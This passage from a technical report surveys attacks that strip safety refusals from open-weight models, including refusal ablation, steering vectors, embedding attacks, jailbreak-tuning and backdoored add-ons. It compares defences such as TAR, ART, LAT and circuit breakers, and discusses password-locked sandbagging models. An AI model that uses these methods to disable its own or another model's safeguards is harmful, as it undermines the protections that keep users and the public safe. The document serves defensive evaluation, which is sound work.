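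The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard. The abstract reports substantial increases in harmful responses and concludes that defences against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks. Only the Llama model, the smallest of the three, had such a defence. SafeLM's safety comes from its pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and Qwen is a general-purpose model. The finding agrees with the results for SEAM but adds only one small model to the evidence on fine-tuning defences. The paper also recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights before releasing a model, which is sound advice whether or not the conclusion holds for other fine-tuning defences.

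### Training against ablation

If a defence fails because its training never included ablation, the obvious remedy is to include it. Kuo and colleagues call their version abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. At intervals during training, it computes a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where ablation would help an attacker most. It then trains the model against that edit. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the edited weights and $\ell(\tilde\theta)$ the edited model's loss on harmful answers. The term that resists ablation is

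$$L_{\text{ar}} = -\log\big(\ell(\tilde\theta) + \varepsilon\big)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. Lowering $L_{\text{ar}}$ makes harmful answers less probable in the edited model. The logarithm weakens the push as the loss grows, which helps to stop this term from overwhelming the rest of the training. Another term preserves the unedited model's behaviour.

ART uses the same shortcut as TAR. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones:

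$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(\gamma_{\text{ar}} \nabla_{\tilde\theta} L_{\text{ar}} + \gamma_{\text{ret}} \nabla_\theta L_{\text{ret}}\big)$$

The two $\gamma$s set the balance between resisting ablation and preserving behaviour. Simulating ablation takes much less compute than simulating a fine-tuning run, because it only requires calculating a few averages and projections.

The table shows the results for Gemma 3 1B on BeaverTails, along with the share of ordinary, harmless instructions that each model refused.

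| Existing defence | Ablation success | Ablation success with ART | Harmless refusals | Harmless refusals with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 49% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| SEAM | 80% | 64% | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| TAR | 76% | 55% | 13.5% | 5.0% |

ART nearly halved the attack's success rate on the model without another defence, but made that model refuse one harmless instruction in nine. On the model with TAR, it reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. ART had little effect on answer quality, as the score for similarity to reference answers fell from 25.8 to 24.9 without another defence and rose slightly with SEAM or TAR. Adding prefilling to the attack undid part of ART's benefit, raising the success rate on the model protected only by ART from 49% to 67%.

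On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training against ablation with ART alone lowered the success rate of ablation from 99.0% to 65.0% but left that of fine-tuning almost unchanged (76.8% against 76.6%). This is clearer evidence than the failures of TAR and SEAM that the two threats differ.

Kuo and colleagues present ART as an addition to other defences. Combining it with TAR gave the lowest success rate for fine-tuning attacks, 43.0%, but ablation succeeded 67.0% of the time, slightly more often than against ART alone. Against SEAM and ART together, ablation succeeded 78.0% of the time. On Gemma, too, ART resisted ablation best without either of the other defences. Layering therefore gives broader protection, but the defences also seem to interfere with one another.

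The test somewhat favoured ART, since the attack resembled the one simulated in its training. An attacker could instead edit many layers at once or remove several directions. Other defences against ablation have larger reported gains. One, summarised by Young, trains a model against removal of its refusal direction, and it cut the attack's success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Another teaches the model to refuse again after random ablations, and it cut success by about 95%. A third adds a decoy direction to distort the attacker's averages. It lowered the success of an automated weight edit from 88.7% to 18%, but Russinovich notes that an attacker who estimates the direction again can raise it to 65%.

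These defences mostly protect a model from an attacker who looks for a refusal direction. As Young points out, they may not help against an attack that does not use one, such as the optimised edit of the weight matrices that he tested.

### Removing what the refusal protects

Kuo and colleagues argue from ART's limits that robust protection will require removing a model's harmful knowledge. Refusal training affects whether the model uses that knowledge but leaves it in place. Like ablation, fine-tuning attacks often succeed by removing the refusal without teaching the model anything new.

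If that were possible, it would help against most of the attacks in this report. Steering a model or ablating a direction can make it willing to answer, but can't supply facts the model never learned. An attacker would have to teach it those facts, which takes accurate data and usually training. Fine-tuning defences might then be useful again, because they were designed for that kind of attack.

One way to attempt this is unlearning, in which developers train an existing model to lose part of its knowledge. In Tamirisa and colleagues' paper, an unlearning method called RMU lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 70.5% to 31.2%, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to 64.9% on average, recovering more than four fifths of the loss. Some of the attacks trained the model on related texts, so they may have taught it facts as well as recovering them. Still, such a quick recovery suggests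 that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. TAR kept the score much lower, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge, as described above.

The alternative is to filter harmful material out of the pretraining data. There is some evidence that this makes it harder to teach open-weight models harmful behaviour from a few examples. But Russinovich points out that filtering can't protect a model that has already been trained, and that a developer who filtered too little would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of the process.

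*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested ablation on filtered models. The models were versions of SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion weights, and their developers had added safety measures to the pretraining one at a time. The first version was trained only on texts that classifiers rated safe. Later versions added harmful passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags marking harmful content, and examples of refusals. The ablation removed one direction from the activations while the model ran and left the weights unchanged.

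The model with only filtering refused fewer of the 50 harmful requests after ablation than before. The model that combined all the measures still refused most of them, with the smallest change of any safety-pretrained model. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that combining the measures spreads safety over more of the model's representation, so removing one direction does less damage.

The study counted refusals and did not check whether the answers contained anything dangerous, so it does not yet test whether knowledge was removed. A filtered model that stopped refusing would be counted as having failed, even if it lacked the knowledge to give a harmful answer.

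The study's method of choosing the direction also has a problem. According to the paper's description, the researchers subtracted each group's average, harmful or harmless, from that group's activations, then took the direction in which the remaining values varied most. If the description is exact, this removed the difference between the two averages, which is the signal Arditi and colleagues used. For example, suppose the harmful activations are $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$ and the harmless ones are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The averages differ by $(4, 0)$. After the subtraction, both groups become $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so the direction of greatest variation is $(0, 1)$, at right angles to the difference.

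The attack reduced refusals in several models, so the chosen direction must have been relevant to at least some of them. But a model that withstood this attack may not withstand a better one. Qwen3, which had no special pretraining, showed no loss of refusals in the same experiment. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also found brittleness in models including SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which also comes from safety pretraining.

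Russinovich tried a compromise, called Fool's Gold, that leaves the knowledge in the model but makes its answers unreliable after an attack. Like ART, the method simulates ablation during training. It trains the ablated model to give fluent answers in which an important detail is wrong, while the unedited model still refuses. In seven of the eight models tested, 51% to 90% of the ablated model's answers to unseen hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in ablated models without the defence.

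The knowledge is still in the model, so an attacker can recover some of it. Russinovich drew 64 answers from Qwen3-14B, took the most common version of each detail, and reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests. Some other models revealed considerably more. The defence also fails if a clean copy of the original model is public, and it does not protect against attackers who fine-tune on correct information.

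Removing knowledge does little against the many harmful requests that don't depend on specialised facts. Writing a convincing scam email takes much the same skill as writing an ordinary business letter, so a developer can't remove the ability to write one without weakening the ability to write the other. Protection against such requests has to come from refusal or from filters outside the model, and an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

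## TamperBench: both kinds of attack on the same models

Kuo and colleagues compared ablation with fine-tuning on a handful of defended models, but their judge and selection of requests varied between experiments. TamperBench, the benchmark by Hossain and colleagues, runs eight fine-tuning attacks and one activation attack against the same 21 open-weight models and scores them all the same way. Fine-tuning generally did more damage, although the comparison was uneven. The benchmark also tests the reverse of Kuo and colleagues' question, because some of the 21 models had training meant to withstand disturbed activations. That training mostly did not stop fine-tuning attacks.

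### The StrongREJECT score and the limit on lost ability

The benchmark measures harm with a score called StrongREJECT. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed it because many researchers were counting any reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply was useless. A judge model decides whether a reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The score is

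$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply that answers the request and gets ratings of 4 and 3 scores $(0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625$. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing but empty reply.

An average score therefore differs from an attack success rate. After malicious attacks, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused about 10% of requests, and its average ratings were 4.82 and 4.75. On a scale from 0 to 1, these ratings are about 0.96 and 0.94, which average 0.95. Multiplying by the share of requests answered gives $0.90 \times 0.95$, or roughly the 0.85 that Hossain and colleagues report for the model. So a score of 0.85 means the model answered about nine requests in ten, nearly all of them in detail.

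To check the score, Souly and colleagues had five people label 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, StrongREJECT was on average 0.012 higher than the human labels, while a search for stock refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two sets of replies, and that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions.

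The judge rates how convincing a reply is, not whether it is correct. A model whose abilities have been severely damaged by an attack might still give fluent, confident and wrong instructions. Hossain and colleagues therefore reject any attack that lowers a model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, by more than 10% of its starting value. Qwen3-8B starts at 59%, so it must still score at least about 53% after an attack. Without this limit, the full fine-tuning run with the highest StrongREJECT score left Qwen3-8B at 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

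The limit is useful only to the extent that MMLU-Pro accuracy reflects a model's other abilities. Hossain and colleagues defend the choice of MMLU-Pro by showing that when accuracy on it fell by 10% or more, scores on four other tests also fell that much in 79–89% of cases. But the limit relies on other abilities holding up when MMLU-Pro accuracy does, and these percentages don't establish that.

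### Fine-tuning attacks

The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. They included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model and each fine-tuning attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit.

Two of the eight fine-tuning attacks used only harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens safety by accident. The other six used harmful examples. Three of these were forms of jailbreak-tuning, which inserts a jailbreak prompt into the examples. In the "competing objectives" form, the prompt puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to be safe. The table gives the average score over all 21 models.

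| Attack | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning on French translations | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | 0.76 |

Competing objectives, a form of jailbreak-tuning, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. But its lead over plain fine-tuning is small, so an attacker who knew nothing about jailbreak-tuning would do almost as well. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under the attack that was most effective against it.

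Low scores among the small models don't indicate safety. Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, below the 0.84 of Qwen3-8B-Base, because it wrote vaguer answers. The two models refused about equally often (12% and 10%). In a shorter test, size did not protect the larger models either. Under LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

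Post-training had no consistent effect either. The post-trained Qwen3 models were somewhat harder to corrupt than their base versions, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 models ended up more harmful than theirs, apparently because they were better at following instructions of any kind.

### The embedding attack

The remaining attack does not change the weights. When a person types a prompt, the residual stream can start only from vectors in the model's embedding table. Someone who runs the model can bypass the table and feed in any vectors they like. If the table held only $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, a typed prompt could use only those two vectors, but an attacker could insert $(0.3, 0.9)$, which corresponds to no word.

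The attacker finds useful vectors by gradient descent. For a harmful request $x$ and the opening $y$ of a compliant answer, the search is for

$$\min_{e_1, \dots, e_k} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_k)$$

where $e_1, \dots, e_k$ are the inserted vectors and the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. This resembles the training of a ReFT intervention, but the inserted vectors enter before the first layer and every layer then processes them. ReFT, steering and ablation change activations further along. The embedding attack is in this respect close to a prompt attack, since it supplies an input that nobody could type.

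Hossain and colleagues tested the method from Schwinn and Geisler's *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and found that it raised harmfulness comparatively little on models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Schwinn and Geisler, however, reported a success rate of 100% on every model they attacked, including Llama-2-7b-Chat, Vicuna-7b and two models with a defence called circuit breakers.

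Part of the gap comes from differences in scoring. Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 replies per request during the attack and counted the request as answered if any reply succeeded. Before they counted multiple replies, the success rate on the circuit-breaker models was 51.7% for Llama 3 and 57.2% for Mistral. They also used a HarmBench classifier, which gives a yes or no, while StrongREJECT gives partial marks. They read 20 replies that the classifier had marked as successes and found one mistake, so judging errors can't explain much of the gap.

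Unequal effort probably explains some of the remaining difference. TamperBench ran 40 trials of each fine-tuning attack per model and reported the best score. It ran the embedding attack in only one fixed configuration, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The embedding attack is very sensitive to its settings. An earlier evaluation measured a 9.6% success rate on the Llama 3 circuit-breaker model, and Schwinn and Geisler raised this to 51.7% just by changing the optimiser and the starting vectors. The evidence that the embedding attack is weaker than fine-tuning is therefore suggestive at best.

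The embedding attack's result also doesn't show how other activation attacks would rank. Hossain and colleagues mention refusal ablation as a form of tampering but report no results for it, or for steering vectors or ReFT. Unlike the embedding attack, refusal ablation removes the refusal direction throughout the model and doesn't need an input that survives every layer. In *Badllama 3*, ablation and ReFT did about as well as QLoRA on Llama 3 8B, which is a better guide to how they compare with fine-tuning than the embedding attack's result.

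### Three ways to train on activations

The defended models in TamperBench include three whose developers worked on the activations directly, by different means.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alternates between attacking the activations and repairing the model. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a version aimed at specific harmful behaviour. For each harmful request, gradient descent finds a small disturbance $\delta$ to the residual stream that makes a harmful answer $\tilde y$ as likely as possible:

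$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(\tilde y \mid h + \delta)$$

The weights then change so that the model gives the refusal $y$ in spite of that disturbance:

$$\min_\theta -\log p_\theta(y \mid h + \delta)$$

The number $\epsilon$ caps the size of the disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four layers spread through the model, and only at the tokens of the prompt. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their full training recipe reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 48.8% to 6.8% and of GCG from 19.7% to 0.9%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Ordinary refusal training on the same kind of data had already lowered those success rates to 13.5% and 3.9%, so LAT accounts for only part of the reduction.

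ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) trains a model against refusal ablation instead of searching for a disturbance to train against. As mentioned earlier, this defence cut the success rate of ablation attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) remove the refusal direction during a share of the training steps on harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. They recompute the direction every few steps because it moves as the weights change. This takes only a few extra forward passes, so by their count ReFAT uses about a tenth of the compute that LAT does.

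Yu and colleagues chose ablation because prompt attacks also seem to suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had seen this with one adversarial string on one small model. Yu and colleagues found the same tendency in four kinds of jailbreak on three models, and the jailbreaks largely stopped working when they restored the activations' usual component along that direction. Consistent with this, ReFAT also helped against prompt attacks, lowering PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 29.9% to 11.5%.

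Circuit breakers involve no disturbance during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, take the activations that the original model has while it processes harmful text, and train the new model to have different ones. If $h_0$ is the original activation and $h$ the new one, the loss on harmful text is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h \cdot h_0}{\lVert h \rVert\, \lVert h_0 \rVert}\right)$$

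This is the cosine similarity, with negative values counted as zero, so training stops pushing the two activations apart once they are at right angles. For $h_0 = (3, 4)$, an activation of $(4, -3)$ gives a loss of 0. A second loss, $\lVert h - h_0 \rVert$, keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The aim is for a model that starts a harmful answer, for whatever reason, to produce nonsense instead of completing it.

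Zou and colleagues reported that, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate of an attack that manipulates internal representations fell from 91.2% to 8.7%, and that of an embedding attack fell from 80.4% to 9.6%, with almost no loss of general ability. Schwinn and Geisler overturned the embedding attack result within weeks.

A model can also resist one activation attack and not another. Yu and colleagues ran refusal ablation on the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had trained with LAT. The attack succeeded 45.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% on the ordinary model. LAT had prepared the model for small disturbances at four layers, whereas ablation changes the activations at every layer by however much is needed.

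### Those defences against fine-tuning

Nearly all the malicious attacks in TamperBench were fine-tuning attacks. After these attacks, the models defended with LAT, ReFAT or circuit breakers refused between about 9% and 13% of harmful requests. The undefended model refused 10%, so fine-tuning had removed whatever these methods taught the models about refusing.

CRL, a successor to circuit breakers that also pulls the activations for different harmful prompts together, did no better against malicious attacks, averaging 0.85, the same as the undefended model. It did give some protection against accidents, scoring 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless text, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

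There is a plausible reason for the failure. Divide the model into the layers up to the disturbed one, $f_\theta$, and the layers after it, $g_\theta$. LAT trains the model so that

$$g_\theta\big(f_\theta(x) + \delta\big)$$

leads to a refusal for small $\delta$. After a fine-tuning attack has changed the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the model instead computes

$$g_{\theta + \Delta\theta}\big(f_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(x)\big)$$

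Fine-tuning may change $f$ by no more than the disturbances that the defence covered, but it also changes the later layers, which had learned to refuse despite a disturbance. An attack on the activations leaves those layers, $g_\theta$, as the defender trained them. The same argument applies to ReFAT. For circuit breakers, the attacker's training can make the activations for harmful text useful again.

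TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, was the only one of the five defences that clearly preserved the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues found that the TAR model still refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, and its worst score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. With a second, smaller judge, its average score under malicious attacks was 0.41, compared with 0.76 without a defence. An attacker would therefore have to try more attacks to find one that worked well, but would still find one.

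The TAR defense made the model much less capable. Before any attack, the TAR model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Format explains some of the gap, since 22% of the TAR model's replies didn't give the letter of an answer, but the score rose only to 24% when a judge model graded the content of the replies instead. The limit on lost ability also means less here, because it is relative to each model's own starting score. An attacked TAR model had to score only about 16%, and an attacker might well prefer a different model to one that weak.

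Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves, to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Their application of TAR lowered the average score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models. With Booster, the average score stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to below 10%, but their average score under attack was still at least 0.70.

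The defences had a better chance against weaker attacks. When the attacker trained for at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful, a carefully tuned Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster and of a simplified TAR, tuned or not. A defence that works only against the weaker attacks may suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and checks their data, but it would do little to protect a model that anyone can download.

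### How resistance varies across attacks

TamperBench shows that particular defences fail, but it has too few defended models to show whether models that resist one attack generally resist another. Che and colleagues' study is better suited to this. They applied eight kinds of unlearning to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions at different points in each. Adding a published TAR model gave them 65 models with varying amounts of suppressed knowledge about hazardous biology. They attacked each model in eleven ways: five used prompts, one perturbed the input embeddings, one perturbed activations inside the model, and four changed the weights.

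The table shows accuracy on the hazardous questions for the best version from some of the methods. Guessing scores 25%. The last column shows answer quality before any attack, scored out of 10.

| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
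| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge and kept answer quality high. The best prompt attack recovered only two points, but the best tampering attack recovered nearly all of the knowledge. TAR again resisted tampering best but left the model hardly usable.

Sheshadri and colleagues found some evidence that LAT helps against fine-tuning. They trained another model, Zephyr-7B, to unlearn hazardous knowledge, then repeatedly fine-tuned it on two examples. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when they had not used LAT, and 59.9% when they had. LAT showed no such advantage in Che and colleagues' table, where the best tampering attack closed about 70% of the gap for RMU alone and 84% for RMU with LAT. Their fine-tuning attacks used up to 128 examples, and the table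 reports only the most successful attack on each model. LAT may slow down a very small fine-tuning attack without stopping a slightly larger one.

To see how the attacks relate, Che and colleagues recorded how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, then used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the differences between models. Three patterns explained 89% of the variation. The first separated the two attacks that fine-tuned on biology texts from the other nine, the same divide described in the section on ReFT.

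Unlike the other nine attacks, the two outliers train the model on relevant material, which can teach it facts as well as recover them. The division isn't quite between weights and activations, because two of the nine also change the weights. One fine-tunes the model on unrelated harmless text, and the other, pruning, deletes weights that seem unimportant.

The activation attacks had more in common with prompt attacks. When the embedding and internal attacks extracted more knowledge from a model, prompt attacks tended to as well. This fits the description of the embedding attack as a prompt that nobody could type. The relationship was weaker for private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, whose results remained clearly related only to those of pruning and harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on biology texts was more like an upper bound on prompt attacks. The better of its two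 versions matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and the private attacks on 60.

These patterns come from a narrow set of models. All 65 descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and eight versions saved from one training run are far from independent. Che and colleagues gave more weight to models that had lost the target knowledge and kept their other abilities, so the badly damaged TAR models hardly influenced the result. They also repeated the experiment on nine other models. Eight were trained to refuse harmful requests, with methods including LAT, circuit breakers and TAR, and the ninth was trained to comply. Tampering worked against every safety method, but nine models were too few to show reliably whether those that resisted tampering also resisted prompts.

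## What the cases share and where they differ

The attacks described so far all require access to the model beyond its text prompt, or a victim who provides that access. Most weaken refusal without giving the model new knowledge. The attacks differ mainly in who can carry them out and what they leave behind. The table compares them with an ordinary fine-tuning attack.

| Case | Access needed | Data and training | Do the stored weights change? | Can it be switched per request? | Can it go into the weights? | Defences tested |
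|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Attention-head outputs while the model runs | Labelled answers; training only to choose the heads | No | Yes | Yes, as a bias | None |
| Refusal ablation | Residual stream, or the weights file | Harmful and harmless requests; no training | Only if abliterated | Yes, unless abliterated | Yes, exactly in standard designs | TAR, SEAM, RepNoise, Vaccine, LAT, ReFAT, ART |
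| ReFT | Residual stream at chosen tokens | Harmful requests with compliant answers; gradient descent | No | Yes | Not exactly, in general | Ordinary safety training only |
| Everyday steering | Residual stream, or a hosted steering service | Contrasting texts, an SAE feature or random numbers; usually no training | No | Yes | Constant vectors only, as a bias | Refusals added to the data; directions perpendicular to refusal |
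| Planted vector | A victim who installs it, and a copy of the victim's model | 40 slightly altered texts | No | Yes, by the victim | Yes, as a bias | Screening the texts; removing the refusal component |
| Fine-tuning attack | Weights file, or a hosted fine-tuning service | As few as ten harmful examples; gradient descent | Yes, unless kept in an adapter | Only with an adapter | Yes | TAR, SEAM, RepNoise, Vaccine, Booster, LAT, ReFAT, circuit breakers |

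ITI was designed to make models more truthful, but the table includes it because the same technique can also steer refusal, as in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026).

The column on stored weights looks like the clearest division, but it is less clear than it seems. Refusal ablation and constant steering vectors can go into the weights file, as shown earlier, and a fine-tuning attack can stay out of it. An attacker who trains a LoRA correction $BA$ can keep it in a separate file, called an adapter. The program that runs the model then computes

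$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

where $s = 0$ gives the original model and $s = 1$ the fully fine-tuned one. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, varied $s$ in a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had trained to report when someone was steering it. It reported 0% of injected vectors at $s = 0$, 43% at 0.5 and 77% at 0.7. So fine-tuning can have a strength dial too, and a program can load or skip the adapter for each request.

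### Fine-tuning as the worst case

Some researchers would say that steering adds little to the danger from open-weight models, because anyone who can steer a downloaded model can also fine-tune it. Fine-tuning can change far more, since it can adjust billions of numbers and a steering vector has only a few thousand. On this view, a developer should fine-tune the model to be as harmful as possible before release and measure the result. If that model is acceptable, weaker attacks need no separate test. Kuo and colleagues, who showed that ablation gets past fine-tuning defences, agree that fine-tuning is the most expressive class of attack.

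Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran such a test at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using OpenAI's own tools.

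One training run rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science. Other runs were meant to make it as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in cybersecurity, where it had a terminal and 264 practice hacking challenges.

The biology model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the four main tests and lower on the rest. The cybersecurity model did no better than o3 on any test, and without hints it solved none of the simulated network attacks. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for both kinds of risk, and these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The comparison models are from 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the risk from newer open-weight models, but the method doesn't depend on which models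 are compared.

This argument is strong for an undefended model. Once refusals are near zero, ablation can barely reduce them further. Fine-tuning is also so cheap, at the prices given earlier, that steering saves an attacker little money.

Fine-tuning is more expressive than steering, in that some setting of the weights is at least as harmful as nearly anything steering can achieve. But a particular training run may not find that setting, especially if the model is defended against fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of fine-tuning defences in which developers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstood several hundred. A developer's own fine-tuning test can therefore understate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own study. Their training data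 was fairly small, their tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data.

### Why cheaper attacks might still matter

The opposing view starts from what attackers will do, rather than from the most they could do. If fine-tuning a model costs $c_f$ and ablation costs $c_a$, and both would succeed, an attacker only has to pay

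$$\min(c_f,\ c_a)$$

If fine-tuning costs \$1 and ablation costs \$5, a defence that raises the cost of fine-tuning to \$10,000 raises the cost of attacking the model only to \$5, because the attacker can switch to ablation. Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try methods without gradients before fine-tuning anyway. Ablation's success against SEAM shows that a defence built to stop fine-tuning can leave such a method almost as effective as before.

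Che and colleagues found a further reason to test several kinds of attack. They tried to use the results of other attacks on a model to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on it. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could also use attacks on weights and activations. The best combinations usually included attacks from several families. The gain is small, but it suggests that the attacks don't all measure the same weakness.

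This argument rests on more than cost, because some people can steer a model but not train it, and others install a vector without realising that it affects safety. Neither the company that hosts the steering nor the developer who installs the vector would get any warning from a worst-case test of the original model.

### Which argument fits which setting

The worst-case argument is mostly right for an attacker who holds the weights, because they can fine-tune, steer, ablate, or combine these attacks. The exception is a model with a defence that makes fine-tuning hard, because the attacker can switch to an attack the defence doesn't cover. So far this exception has mattered little in practice, since TamperBench found an effective attack on every model, and nearly all the attacks it ran were fine-tuning. It would matter more if someone built a fine-tuning defence that worked.

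The worst attack available to a customer of a hosted service depends on what the host sells. Fine-tuning is not the worst case if customers can steer but not fine-tune, as in Korznikov and colleagues' test of Goodfire's "brand identity" feature. If customers can fine-tune but not steer, fine-tuning is the main threat, but the host also has more ways to respond. Hossain and colleagues point out that some defences act during fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards, and that both need central control, which a host has. Few companies have sold steering, so for now this reason for testing it applies to only a few products.

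An attacker may not need access to a deployer's computer if the deployer installs a component made by someone else. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* notes that earlier steering attacks generally needed direct access to the running model or its hidden states. Its attack instead hides the intervention in a sparse autoencoder that other people download, and they provide that access by installing it. A fine-tuning test by the model's original developer can't detect this attack, because the developer tested the model without the autoencoder.

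A malicious LoRA adapter could reach the victim in the same way as a malicious steering vector, and it also leaves the original weights file unchanged until someone merges it into the model. In this setting, whether the attacker distributes a complete model or an add-on matters more than whether the attack uses fine-tuning or steering. Steering vectors may attract less suspicion, since a file that supposedly just makes a model write in lowercase sounds harmless.

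### Adding ability and removing refusal

A harmful request succeeds only if the model is willing to answer and able to answer well:

$$P(\text{useful answer}) = P(\text{answers}) \times P(\text{useful} \mid \text{answers})$$

Refusal ablation raises the share of requests a model answers, while training can also raise the share of those answers that are useful. If a model answers 5% of requests and 60% of those answers are useful, removing refusal entirely raises the share of requests that get a useful answer from 3% to 60%. To go beyond 60%, an attacker has to make the model more capable or supply the missing information some other way.

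Wallace and colleagues attribute gpt-oss's biology gains after training partly to the loss of refusals and partly to greater ability. The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused them, and after training it beat the human experts' score. In cybersecurity, the released model never refused the test questions, so removing refusal could not help. Training on hacking challenges raised its score on the hardest ones by less than the margin of error. An ablation test would probably have found a large effect on that set of biology questions and none in cybersecurity.

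Young describes a similar split between willingness and capability in a study of a security task. Removing a single direction raised the model's unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on the task only rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

Steering can still raise a measured ability if the model has been hiding it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied models trained to perform a task well only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often recovered the ability without the password. A later study, *The Elicitation Game*, found that fine-tuning worked on such models but adding a steering vector did not.

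Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, dispute the finding about steering. Their method replaces an activation's component along a direction $v$, of length 1, with a fixed value $t$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t\,v$$

This is the same operation that *Steering Externalities* performs with its JSON vector. Here $t$ is the average value when the model is performing well. Setting $t = 0$ gives the formula for refusal ablation, applied to a different direction.

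The choice of $t$ matters because the lock behaves like a threshold. In one small Qwen model, the component averaged −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the component had moved about 61% of the way from the locked average to the unlocked one, to roughly 31. Ablation sets the component to 0, which is below that threshold, and it recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. Setting the component to 68 recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy.

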